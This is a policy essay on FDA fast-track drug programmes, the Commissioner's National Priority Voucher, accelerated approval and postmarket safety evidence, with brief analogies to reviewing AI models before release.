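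The FDA has sorted drugs for more than thirty years, mostly by expected benefit and less by suspected danger. Judging by Grabowski and Wang's figures on boxed warnings, the drugs it reviews faster are, on average, more dangerous. This makes sense if those drugs are much better than existing treatments. Otherwise, patients bear the extra risk of a quick review for little benefit.

### The established fast tracks

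The FDA has several long-standing ways to speed up a drug. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) describes the first three in the table. *우선심사 바우처* (이, 2026), a guide from the South Korean news site Newsway, explains the fourth.

| Route | Who decides | Test | What the product gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review, 1992 | FDA staff, when the application arrives | Significant improvement expected over existing treatments | A review goal of 6 months instead of 10 |
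| Fast Track, 1997 | FDA staff, usually during human trials | Serious condition, and potential to meet an unmet need | Closer contact with the FDA, which can review the application in parts |
| Breakthrough designation, 2012 | FDA staff, usually after the first or second phase of trials | Early evidence from patients of a substantial improvement | The Fast Track benefits, plus intensive advice from senior managers |
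| Tradable priority review voucher | The FDA awards it for one drug; its holder picks the drug that uses it | None for the drug that uses it | A review up to four months shorter |

The tests differ a lot in strictness. A company can get Fast Track with laboratory or animal data, and the FDA counts depression and diabetes as serious conditions, as well as cancer and AIDS, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development* (Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023). Breakthrough designation requires results from patients. A separate route, accelerated approval, changes the evidence the FDA accepts.

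A company earns a tradable voucher by developing a treatment for a neglected group, such as children with a rare disease, and can then use it on any other drug or sell it. The voucher doesn't improve the second drug's chance of approval, and whoever uses it pays the FDA an extra fee. The agency was still running the programme in September 2026, when it set the next year's fee, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

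Tradable vouchers may be a good reward for research that companies would otherwise neglect, but they are a poor way to choose which drugs get faster reviews. The company that expects to earn the most from an earlier launch will pay the most for a voucher, and its product could easily be the fifth cholesterol drug on the market. If an AI agency gave developers similar vouchers for good safety research, a developer could use one on the model that most needed a long review.

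### What breakthrough designation changed

Chandra and colleagues studied 396 new drugs approved from 2006 to 2018, 60 of which had breakthrough designation. Designated drugs were more often cancer drugs and more often on other fast tracks too, so comparing them directly with the rest would be misleading. The researchers therefore matched the designated drugs with similar ones from before the programme began in July 2012, which would probably have qualified if it had existed. They also matched undesignated drugs with earlier ones, and compared how much each group had changed over time.

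Designated drugs took 23% less time to get from the start of their final phase of trials to the application for approval. One version of the estimate put the difference at 356 days, far more than the four months that priority review takes off the FDA's review goal. The designation did not affect the length of the FDA's review. The journal version by Chandra and colleagues, published in February 2026, gives the same 23%. A related paper by Stern (2024), one of the same researchers, used comparison drugs chosen by FDA experts and estimated that the designation shortened late-stage development by 30%.

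The time savings seem to have come from the advice of senior officials. Fast Track drugs get most of the same benefits without that advice, and their development times did not fall after 2012. The time saved in the final phase was also larger for less experienced companies, which probably had more to learn from the FDA about designing trials.

Chandra and colleagues found no detectable rise in adverse-event reports per patient, and they could rule out an increase of more than about 20%. Total reports did rise, but they argue that the rate per patient matters more because doctors may prescribe designated drugs more widely. They followed each drug for only two to six months after approval, which is long enough to catch a sudden surge in injuries, but most boxed warnings come later. The comparison group was also small, with only 23 distinct earlier drugs matched to the 60 designated ones.

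Part of the time saved came from simpler trials. Designated drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to have final-phase trials that assigned patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to have trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. Both precautions guard against bias. So breakthrough designation seems to change how much evidence is enough, as well as speeding up development.

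According to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, FDA officials attribute the weaker evidence to the diseases involved. Withholding a promising drug from dying patients may be unethical, and a control group adds little if most patients given the drug see tumours shrink that never shrink by themselves. This explains some of the difference, but the earlier drugs in the comparison treated the same broad types of disease and had stricter trials. Either the FDA's advice made companies more willing to run simple trials or the matching missed important differences between the drugs.

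The FDA got no extra money for the programme. Senior officials took time for it from other work, which may have included generic drugs and manufacturing problems. Chandra and colleagues did not measure the effect on that work. Chandra's co-author Kathleen Miller works at the FDA.

### How many fast-tracked drugs were real advances

The FDA gives its fast tracks to a large share of new drugs. Of the 666 approved from 2003 to 2022, Michaeli and colleagues found that 55% had priority review and 32% had Fast Track designation. The share of new drugs with Breakthrough designation grew from 12% in 2013 to 35% in 2022.

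Major advances are rarer than priority reviews. *Therapeutic Value Assessments of Novel Medicines in the US and Europe, 2018-2019* found added-benefit ratings for 57 new drugs, and 18 of them (32%) were rated as having high added value. If that share held for new drugs in general, at most 32 of every 100 would be major advances, while 55 got priority review. At least 23 of those 55 would not be major advances, even if every major advance got priority review. This is only a rough check because the two samples cover different years.

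Breakthrough designation now covers about as many drugs as there are major advances, but they may not be the same drugs. Michaeli and colleagues conclude that specially designated drugs bring patients more benefit on average, but they also write in the same article that there is no conclusive evidence that these drugs are more effective than those approved through the standard process. In a survey that Chandra and colleagues cite, doctors frequently overestimated how well a drug labeled "breakthrough" worked.

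These figures somewhat understate how well the FDA's reviewers sort drugs, because a drug that disappoints later may still have deserved a quick review on the evidence available when the company applied. The reviewers probably do better than chance, but they seem to include many ordinary drugs to avoid missing a good one, and a fast track that more than half of all products use frees little time for the rest.

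### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a much faster review in June 2025. A drug with a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher was to get a decision one to two months after the company submitted a complete application. Each voucher is for one product and, unlike the older kind, can't be sold.

FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities that can qualify a drug:

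- responding to a public health crisis
- an innovative breakthrough therapy
- a large unmet medical need
- moving development or manufacturing to the United States
- affordability

The FDA added affordability to the program's priorities a month after the launch, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA opens national priority fast track*. The last two priorities have little to do with how well a drug works, because a company could qualify with a new factory or a lower price. BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* reported at the launch that only US companies would be eligible, but the French company Sanofi later received a voucher.

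Companies apply with a 350-word statement of interest, according to *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article for which Perrone spoke to seven current or recently departed FDA staff. Review divisions can also nominate drugs they are already examining.

The programme began as a pilot for no more than five drugs. The FDA awarded nine vouchers in October 2025 and had awarded 18 by January. Makary initially said career staff would nominate the drugs, and some early choices did come from reviewers, who deliberately picked drugs they could examine quickly. According to Perrone's sources, senior officials led by Vinay Prasad, the agency's top medical officer, then increasingly made the choices. In one case reviewers learned from GlaxoSmithKline that Prasad had contacted the company about a voucher. Staff were unsure how to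 formally award one to a company that had not asked for one.

Some awards coincided with agreements between companies and the White House. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff hurried to vet vouchers for both companies in time for President Trump's news conference. In December the FDA gave vouchers to two Merck drugs, a cholesterol pill and a cancer drug, on grounds of affordability. Wingrove and Levine reported from internal documents that Merck had not yet applied for approval of either drug and was not expected to apply for the cancer drug until the following October or November. In April 2026, six days after Trump signed an executive order on treatments for mental illness, the FDA gave three more vouchers, two for psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", and one for methylone, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder.

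### How long the voucher reviews took

The target of one to two months covers only the final review. FDA's *FAQs* describe two earlier steps: a pre-submission period of about 60 days, when companies hand over manufacturing data and a draft label, and a shortened check that the application is complete. A company can therefore expect to wait about four months from its first submission, which is still half the roughly eight months that a new molecular entity spends under priority review.

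Some reviews took longer than the target even by the official count. KSL's *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program*, a Reuters story from January, put several reviews at around four months. Lilly said the review of its obesity pill began in early November. The FDA first aimed to decide on 28 March, then moved the date to 10 April, according to BioSpace's *FDA delays decision for Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron, other priority voucher awardees*. Merck's cholesterol pill won approval on 17 July, about three months after the FDA had expected the application.

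By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The vouchers may have saved less time than that. Many were for new uses of drugs already on sale, and Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, told Axios that some of those reviews would probably not have taken 10 months anyway (*FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence*, 2026). The first approval was for an antibiotic that had been sold in the United States for years before its maker discontinued it. Reviewers also preferred easy cases early on, which would make the programme look faster than it was.

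In January Reuters reported that safety and efficacy concerns had slowed two of the reviews. Sanofi wanted to extend its diabetes drug Tzield to new patients, and the FDA had planned to decide by 21 November 2025. Reviewers delayed the decision by more than a month after reports of a seizure, a blood clot and a death that they judged related to treatment. They also added two weeks to the review of bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. They doubted whether time in the sun without pain was a sound measure of benefit, and wanted to check whether people might abuse the drug.

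Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a critic of the programme, called the delays "a very good sign". Reviewers could evidently still miss a target set by the commissioner's office, a right the FDA had reserved when it announced the second batch of vouchers. But if reviewers take extra time whenever they find a problem, companies can count on a two-month decision only when nothing goes wrong.

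Perrone's account of the Lilly review is less reassuring. Lilly asked the FDA to cut its usual 60-day check for completeness to one week, and they agreed on two weeks. Someone involved in the review said that important data on the pill's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that a senior official told the reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A spokesman for the health department declined to discuss the details but said that reviewers could adjust timelines as needed.

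### Who had the authority to approve

The FDA's older fast tracks are based on federal laws and agency regulations. Most of what the agency has published on the national voucher is on its website.

According to Perrone's sources, George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals under the programme because he doubted its legality. Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner and next in line, also declined after looking into the legal position. The job then went to Mallika Mundkur, a deputy of Prasad's. An official who signs an approval certifies that the drug meets the legal standard, and may face an investigation or a lawsuit if the drug later harms people.

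Tidmarsh resigned in November 2025. RAPS noted reports linking the resignation to concerns about the vouchers, but Perrone attributed it to a lawsuit over Tidmarsh's conduct in unrelated matters. The evidence that Tidmarsh refused to sign is stronger than the evidence linking the vouchers to the resignation.

The FDA and its staff also disagree about who makes the decision. Perrone's sources described a vote by a committee of senior leaders under Prasad, in which the staff reviewers had no say. According to the FDA's published account, this committee, now called the Review Council, makes a non-binding recommendation, and the relevant centre decides in the usual way. The FDA may have changed the procedure after the criticism, or its practice may have differed from the formal rule. In either case, a reviewer would find it hard to resist a recommendation from the agency's top officials.

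Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, thinks the law gives a commissioner broad discretion over how the agency handles reviews. The FDA cites three statutes as its authority. Nobody seems to dispute that the FDA may review a drug quickly. The legal risk is greater if officials skipped required steps, because a later administration or a court could then question the approval, which would hurt both the company and the agency.

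Other critics doubted that the target was feasible. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, said there was no scientific precedent for a review of one to two months and that the FDA lacked the staff to do its usual detailed work in that time. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

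The health department replied that the programme prioritised rigorous science. The FDA also points out that voucher drugs must meet the same approval standards as other drugs. No evidence so far shows that voucher drugs are less safe, but the first approval came only in December 2025, so it is too early to tell.

### The programme in late 2026

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved the programme. The council of political appointees is dormant, according to *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026). Companies can still apply, but their applications don't advance. The health department says that the pilot is ongoing and that the FDA is using comments from a June public hearing to refine it.

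Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still pending. Five more voucher drugs have been approved since Makary left. Reuters found that Merck's cholesterol pill and a drug for pancreatic cancer did not go through the council. The cancer drug's review took about as long as is usual for breakthrough cancer drugs under the FDA's existing procedures, so the voucher may not have sped it up.

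The companies still waiting can no longer rely on the promised date. Compass Pathways, which holds one of the psilocybin vouchers, had finished submitting its application by 9 November, three days before the Reuters report. It may get a decision in two months or wait as long as an ordinary applicant. The next commissioner could revive or end the vouchers, and nobody knows who that will be. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November. Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, expects the choice to fall to a Democratic-controlled Congress.

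### Scientific and political discretion

Priority review and the national voucher both depend on officials' judgment, so the voucher's troubles don't count against discretion in general. The two differ mainly in what officials judge. For priority review, they judge whether a drug substantially improves on existing treatment, and another scientist could check their answer against the trial results. For the voucher, they judge whether a company's price cut serves the national interest, a political question to which almost any answer is defensible. Officials who want to reward a company can do so much more easily with the voucher, even if they publish the test.

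Political leaders have a legitimate role in setting priorities. A reviewer who reads trial data has no special knowledge of whether the United States should make more of its own antibiotics, and elected officials answer to voters for such choices. They could write the priority into a statute or regulation and leave career staff to decide which drugs meet it. Under the voucher programme, senior appointees chose individual companies and then sat on the council that discussed whether to approve those companies' drugs. Fernandez Lynch called this "the worst of both worlds", because the risk of political influence was serious and many of the drugs might have qualified for an existing fast track.

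A fast track that depends on one official's discretion is also unreliable for the companies it favours. Priority review has lasted since 1992, under presidents of both parties, while the national voucher stopped less than a year after its launch, when the official who backed it left. By July 2026 even industry groups were asking the FDA how it chose drugs and what it planned to do with the pilot, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

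The same could happen with fast-tracking of AI models if officials could count a developer's investments or its relations with the White House as national priorities. A safer test would use only facts about the model, such as how much more capable it is than its predecessor and whether the developer will publish the model's weights. Examiners who are not political appointees would apply the test and record their reasons.

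Examiners could also sort the models after a first look at all of them. In the invented example, they could spend 10 days on each of the ten models and then 50 more on each of the two with the most worrying results, which uses the same 200 review-days. To beat the flat 30 days, they would still need a better than 60% chance of picking out a flawed model that the first look had missed, but they would have ten days of test results to go on. Merger reviewers already do much the same when they use the first 30 days to decide which few deals need a Second Request.

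## Approval on provisional evidence and failures found later

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company is supposed to establish that while the drug is on the market.

### From surrogate endpoint to regular approval

The FDA created this route in 1992, after the AIDS crisis had led patients to demand more flexibility.

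Suppose a company has a drug for advanced lung cancer. For regular approval, it would have to show that patients who take the drug live longer or feel better, which might take four years. For accelerated approval, it can use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for those benefits, such as whether tumours shrink within six months. The FDA may approve the drug if its effect on the surrogate endpoint is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Neither federal law nor the FDA has defined "reasonably likely", according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

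The company can then start selling the drug, with a label stating that its clinical benefit is not established. It must also run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial finds no benefit, or the company doesn't meet the FDA's requirements, the drug may have to leave the market, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*.

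A surrogate such as tumour shrinkage can mislead, because a tumour may shrink for a few months and then grow back, and a toxic drug can shorten the lives of patients whose tumours respond to it. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the surrogates in cancer trials are only weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life. Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020.

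### How many of the cancer drugs proved to help

*Assessment of the clinical benefit of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) reviewed 93 cancer indications (specific uses for which a drug is approved) that received accelerated approval between December 1992 and May 2017. Confirmatory trials found longer survival for 19 of the 93 indications (20%), an improvement in the same surrogate measure used before approval for 19, and an improvement in a different surrogate for 20. Repeating a surrogate result, such as tumour shrinkage, makes that result more certain but doesn't test whether patients benefit from it.

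The year before, an FDA paper had argued that the route was working effectively, as Gyawali recalled in *Only 1 in 5 Cancer Drugs Receiving FDA Accelerated Approval*, an interview about the study. The two sides disagree largely about what counts as confirmation. If improvement in any surrogate measure is enough, 58 of the 93 indications were confirmed.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers newer drugs and also counts better quality of life as a benefit. Of the 129 cancer indications it found with accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023, 46 had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%) and neither for 19 (41%). The other seven still had no results.

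The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine of those conversions came without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Of the 48 conversions in the whole sample, 19 were based on longer survival, 21 on longer progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on tumour response. The other came after a negative trial. Cliff pointed out in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that once the FDA converts an approval, it has less leverage to get trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug.

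Neither study shows that the remaining drugs are useless. A trial may be too small to detect a modest gain, and patients in the comparison group may later get an effective treatment, which narrows the difference in survival. The 43% could also be too high. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* noted that Liu and colleagues had to use other published data where confirmatory trials were still running. Naci and colleagues separately found evidence of longer survival for 27 of 90 indications approved from 2012 to 2020, evidence against it for 30, and no clear answer for 33. I think fewer than half of these approvals have led to a proven benefit that a patient would notice.

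### Late trials

Regulators can't learn much from an unfinished confirmatory trial. In 2022 HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, of which 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, with the longest delay nearly 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

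Those 35 were only about one in eight of all accelerated approvals, and many of the other unfinished trials were recent. But companies have little financial incentive to finish these trials on time. A company with a drug on sale earns the same this year whether or not the trial is on schedule, and a bad result could end the sales. Recruitment may also get harder, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

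*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA converted from accelerated to full approval. Those with a high clinical benefit in the confirmatory trial were converted sooner, while low benefit or safety concerns at the time of accelerated approval were associated with delay. A late trial is therefore some evidence against a drug, although doctors can't tell from the delay alone whether the drug is ineffective or its trial was badly run.

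### Makena

Makena was a drug to reduce the risk of premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011, on the third round of review, because it reduced births before a certain week of pregnancy. The agency's statistical reviewer had doubted that one trial was enough but agreed to leave most of the concerns to a confirmatory trial.

In 2019, that trial found no clinical benefit and no effect on the original surrogate. A committee of outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, but the company refused to withdraw the drug voluntarily. In October 2020 the FDA announced that it intended to withdraw the approval, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. A second committee then voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic copies in April 2023, according to HHS OIG. The drug had been on the market for about eight years before the trial failed,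 and it remained there for more than three years afterwards.

Unlike in a first review, delay after accelerated approval keeps a drug on sale, so a company whose drug has failed can gain from every procedural step.

### Aducanumab and the drugs that followed eteplirsen

Biogen first sought regular approval for its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. It ran two identical trials to see whether the drug slowed mental decline, and stopped both early when an interim analysis suggested that it might not. In the final data, only one trial was positive. The FDA then worked with Biogen on the results and ran a new analysis of a surrogate, the amount of amyloid plaque in patients' brains.

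Ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the positive trial was not primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. On whether the drug affected plaque, five voted yes and six were uncertain, but the FDA never asked them to vote on accelerated approval. The agency's statistical office opposed any approval. Senior officials approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned.

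In 2022 Medicare restricted its coverage of aducanumab to patients in certain clinical trials. Biogen expected to finish the drug's confirmatory trial in October 2026, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2022). But in 2024 it announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, so the trial will not establish whether aducanumab works.

Later evidence has supported amyloid plaque as a surrogate more than it has supported aducanumab. Lecanemab, which also clears plaque and which Biogen helped develop, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit later that year. The officials who approved aducanumab may have been right to trust plaque as a surrogate, but they chose it only after the trials had failed to give a clear answer on mental decline. Switching measures after seeing the data makes it easier to mistake a chance result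 for a real effect.

A lenient decision can also affect later ones. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The agency's review team thought the drug's effect on the surrogate, a muscle protein, was too small to predict a benefit, and advisers voted 8 to 6 that the evidence was inadequate. The head of the drug centre overruled the team, partly because the company might otherwise run out of money for research. The FDA then approved three similar drugs using the same surrogate. A reviewer of one of these drugs found no clear evidence that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Eteplirsen's own confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but was still unfinished in 2024.

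HHS OIG had such concerns about only three of the 24 drugs it examined: Makena, aducanumab and eteplirsen. The office had chosen 10 of the 24 because of complaints in interviews, so this proportion isn't an estimate of how common the problem is.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne from Sarepta, which also makes eteplirsen. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk. In 2024 the agency extended its use to older patients, though the approval was again provisional for those who could no longer walk.

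Two boys who could not walk later died of acute liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (DMD). The FDA announced in June 2025 that it was investigating (FDA, 2025). In November it added a boxed warning and limited the treatment to patients aged four and over who can walk (AABB, *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy*, 2025). Both boys belonged to a group that the FDA had added after the first approval and removed after the deaths.

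The agency also required a new study to measure the risk of liver injury in about 200 patients, followed for at least 12 months (epocrates, *FDA adds boxed warning to Elevidys, limits use to ambulatory DMD patients*). Elevidys was still on the market in July 2026, but its sales were falling and Sarepta appointed a new chief executive (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

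Extending a provisional approval to new patients is in one way riskier than granting the original approval. Evidence about children who can walk may not apply to heavier, sicker patients, yet doctors and families may take the existing approval as a sign that the treatment is safe for those patients too.

### The powers Congress added in 2022

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval. Companies must report progress on their trials every six months, according to RAPS. A new council of senior FDA officials is meant to keep the agency's decisions consistent.

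The council met twice in 2023, and its one-page report for the year gave no details of its discussions. The inspector general wanted the FDA to define which applications must go to the council, but the agency declined. An official who wants to approve a drug like aducanumab may therefore not have to consult the council.

The FDA first used the faster procedure in February 2024, when it withdrew Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. Its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly the agency could remove a drug that still earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FDA withdrew Makena after the new law passed, but it had started that case under the old procedure.

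Withdrawals had begun to speed up before Congress passed the 2022 law. In Liu and colleagues' data, the average time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. HHS OIG found that half of all withdrawals since 1992 had come after January 2021. Any estimate of the law's effect on later improvements will have to account for this trend. The studies with enough follow-up cover only drugs approved before the law, so its effect on confirmed benefits won't be clear for several years.

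### What patients gained from earlier access

The best defence of accelerated approval is that some drugs approved this way work very well. Imatinib, for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the usual example. Patients with such a disease may die before a confirmatory trial is finished.

Naci and colleagues estimated how many years of life early access to cancer drugs added for people covered by Medicare, which insures Americans aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received a drug for one of 90 indications during early access, which ran from accelerated approval until conversion or withdrawal, or until the end of 2020. For each indication, the researchers used survival data from clinical trials to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment. They estimated a total gain of 76,164 life-years by the end of 2022. This is better evidence than Philipson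 and colleagues' estimate for PDUFA, which converted sales into life-years.

The gain averaged about five months per patient but was very uneven. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of it. The other 87 produced about 24,000 life-years. Patients gained nothing from 41 of the 90 indications and lost time from four of them. Early access added $20.1 billion to Medicare's spending, or about $263,000 per life-year, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts often treat as good value. Each life-year cost about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

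These estimates depend on the model. Naci and colleagues assumed no gain where trials had no survival data, which could understate the benefit. They also stopped counting in 2022, when some patients were still alive, and assumed that the trial results held for older patients outside trials, who are often frailer.

Drugs that work spend less time in the provisional stage than drugs that don't. The breast cancer indications with a survival benefit spent an average of 16.3 months there, compared with 36.4 months for those without one. If one drug of each kind treated 1,000 new patients a month, 16,300 patients would get early access to the effective drug and 36,400 to the ineffective one. So even if half of all accelerated approvals were for effective drugs, most patients treated early could receive ineffective ones.

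Shorter confirmatory trials would make early access more cost-effective. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per life-year fell from $263,000 to $179,000.

### Safety problems after approval

A drug can also fail after approval because it turns out to be dangerous. This happens to drugs from every approval route, including drugs with strong evidence of benefit.

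*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

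Other studies report shares from 23% to 69%, mainly because they count different events. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) used a definition like Downing's over a longer period. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hagan, Ender and colleagues, 2021) included warnings that were not boxed. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) counted every safety-related label change for rare-disease drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) counted new warnings and precautions as well as more serious actions.

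| Study | Drugs | Median follow-up | Share with an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new drugs, approved 2001–10 | 11.7 years | 32% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 new drugs, approved 2001–19 | 12.1 years | 23% |
| Hagan and colleagues | 83 antibodies on sale in March 2020 | 4.2 years | 41% |
| Fan and colleagues | 214 orphan drugs, approved 1999–2018 | 6.7 years | 69% |
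| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–20 | At least 4 years | 69% |

Of the 214 orphan drugs, 31 had a severe event, and in 23 of those cases the FDA only strengthened a boxed warning the drug already had. None left the market permanently for safety reasons. The leukaemia drug Iclusig came off sale for two months in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots. It returned because its benefits still seemed to outweigh the risk for a narrow group of patients.

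Antibodies gained new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4 per 100 drug-years on the market, but most of these warnings were about dangers the label had already mentioned less prominently. Boxed warnings about dangers missing from the label appeared at a rate of 0.9 per 100 drug-years. Both rates exclude drugs that had already been withdrawn, so they probably understate the risk of a new antibody.

### Whether accelerated approvals were more dangerous

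Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs with accelerated approval as among other drugs, after adjusting for other characteristics (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.21). Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, which suggests that a quick review is not dangerous in itself. Perhaps the drugs with the clearest evidence were reviewed fastest.

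The pattern was similar among the antibodies, where 12 of the 19 with accelerated approval (63%) later received a safety warning, compared with 22 of the other 64 (34%). But accelerated approval had no significant link to new boxed warnings, and Fan and colleagues did not find that it independently predicted safety events among orphan drugs. The evidence suggests that safety problems are more common after accelerated approval, though it is less consistent for the most serious ones.

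Small trials before approval are one likely reason for the later safety actions, since they miss side effects that a larger trial would catch. Closer monitoring after approval is another likely reason. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had to include safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required those analyses for drugs it already had concerns about, but more thorough checks also find more problems.

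### How long problems take to appear

The 4.2-year median from Downing and colleagues probably understates how long dangers stay hidden. They followed the typical drug for less than 12 years, so they missed most later events. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years. In Frank and colleagues' longer sample, half took more than 12 years.

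Congress tried to shorten this period in 2007 with a law that strengthened safety monitoring and let the FDA require new studies after approval. Doernberg and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after March 2008. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken a safety action on 34 of the 164 earlier drugs (20.7%) and 57 of the 396 later ones (14.4%). After adjusting for the drugs' characteristics, the researchers found no statistically significant change in the time to a first safety action.

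Among drugs with an action in the first five years, however, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This could mean the FDA had become faster at finding dangers that show up early but no better at finding the rest. According to AJMC, the researchers cautioned that they had not designed the study to establish cause and that other changes over time may have contributed.

Orphan drugs approved after October 2013 went about eight times as long as comparable drugs before a first safety action, probably because few people take them. If a drug has only 500 patients in the country, a side effect that affects one in 1,000 may not appear for years.

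### Vioxx and common harms

A drug's danger can also go unnoticed even with millions of users, if it causes a harm that they often suffer anyway. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004. The decisive evidence came from a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Patients on the drug had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with about 0.8 in the placebo group.

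At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would see about one extra event every three years. The patient might well be an older person with arthritis, in whom a heart attack would not be surprising. Among a million users, the same difference means 7,000 extra events a year. The total could therefore exceed 100,000, as in the estimate Chorniy and colleagues cited, without any one doctor noticing anything unusual.

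A small trial would probably miss it too. With 500 patients in each group for a year, researchers would expect about four events on placebo and seven or eight on Vioxx, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 5,000 in each group, they would expect 40 and 75, which is hard to explain by chance.

Rare harms are sometimes easier to trace. Thalidomide caused a deformity so unusual that a few cases alarmed doctors. Doctors also linked the antibody natalizumab to a rare brain infection, and the FDA added a boxed warning in 2006. The agency then watched for the infection in patients taking other antibodies. Hagan and colleagues found that warnings about the infection had preceded the later boxed warnings.

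Regulators therefore can't rely on users' reports to find a modest increase in a common harm. Someone has to compare users with similar people who don't use the product. Downing told Brennan that linking medical records, insurance claims and trials could reveal dangers sooner.

### When provisional release is reasonable

A regulator that approves a product on incomplete evidence needs a study that will supply the missing evidence, and the power to act on the result. Suppose an ineffective drug attracts 1,000 new patients a month. If the confirmatory trial has 18 months left when the drug goes on sale, and withdrawal takes another six months, 24,000 people will receive the drug. If the company instead starts the trial a year after approval, takes four years to finish it and then fights withdrawal for three and a half years, 102,000 people will receive it.

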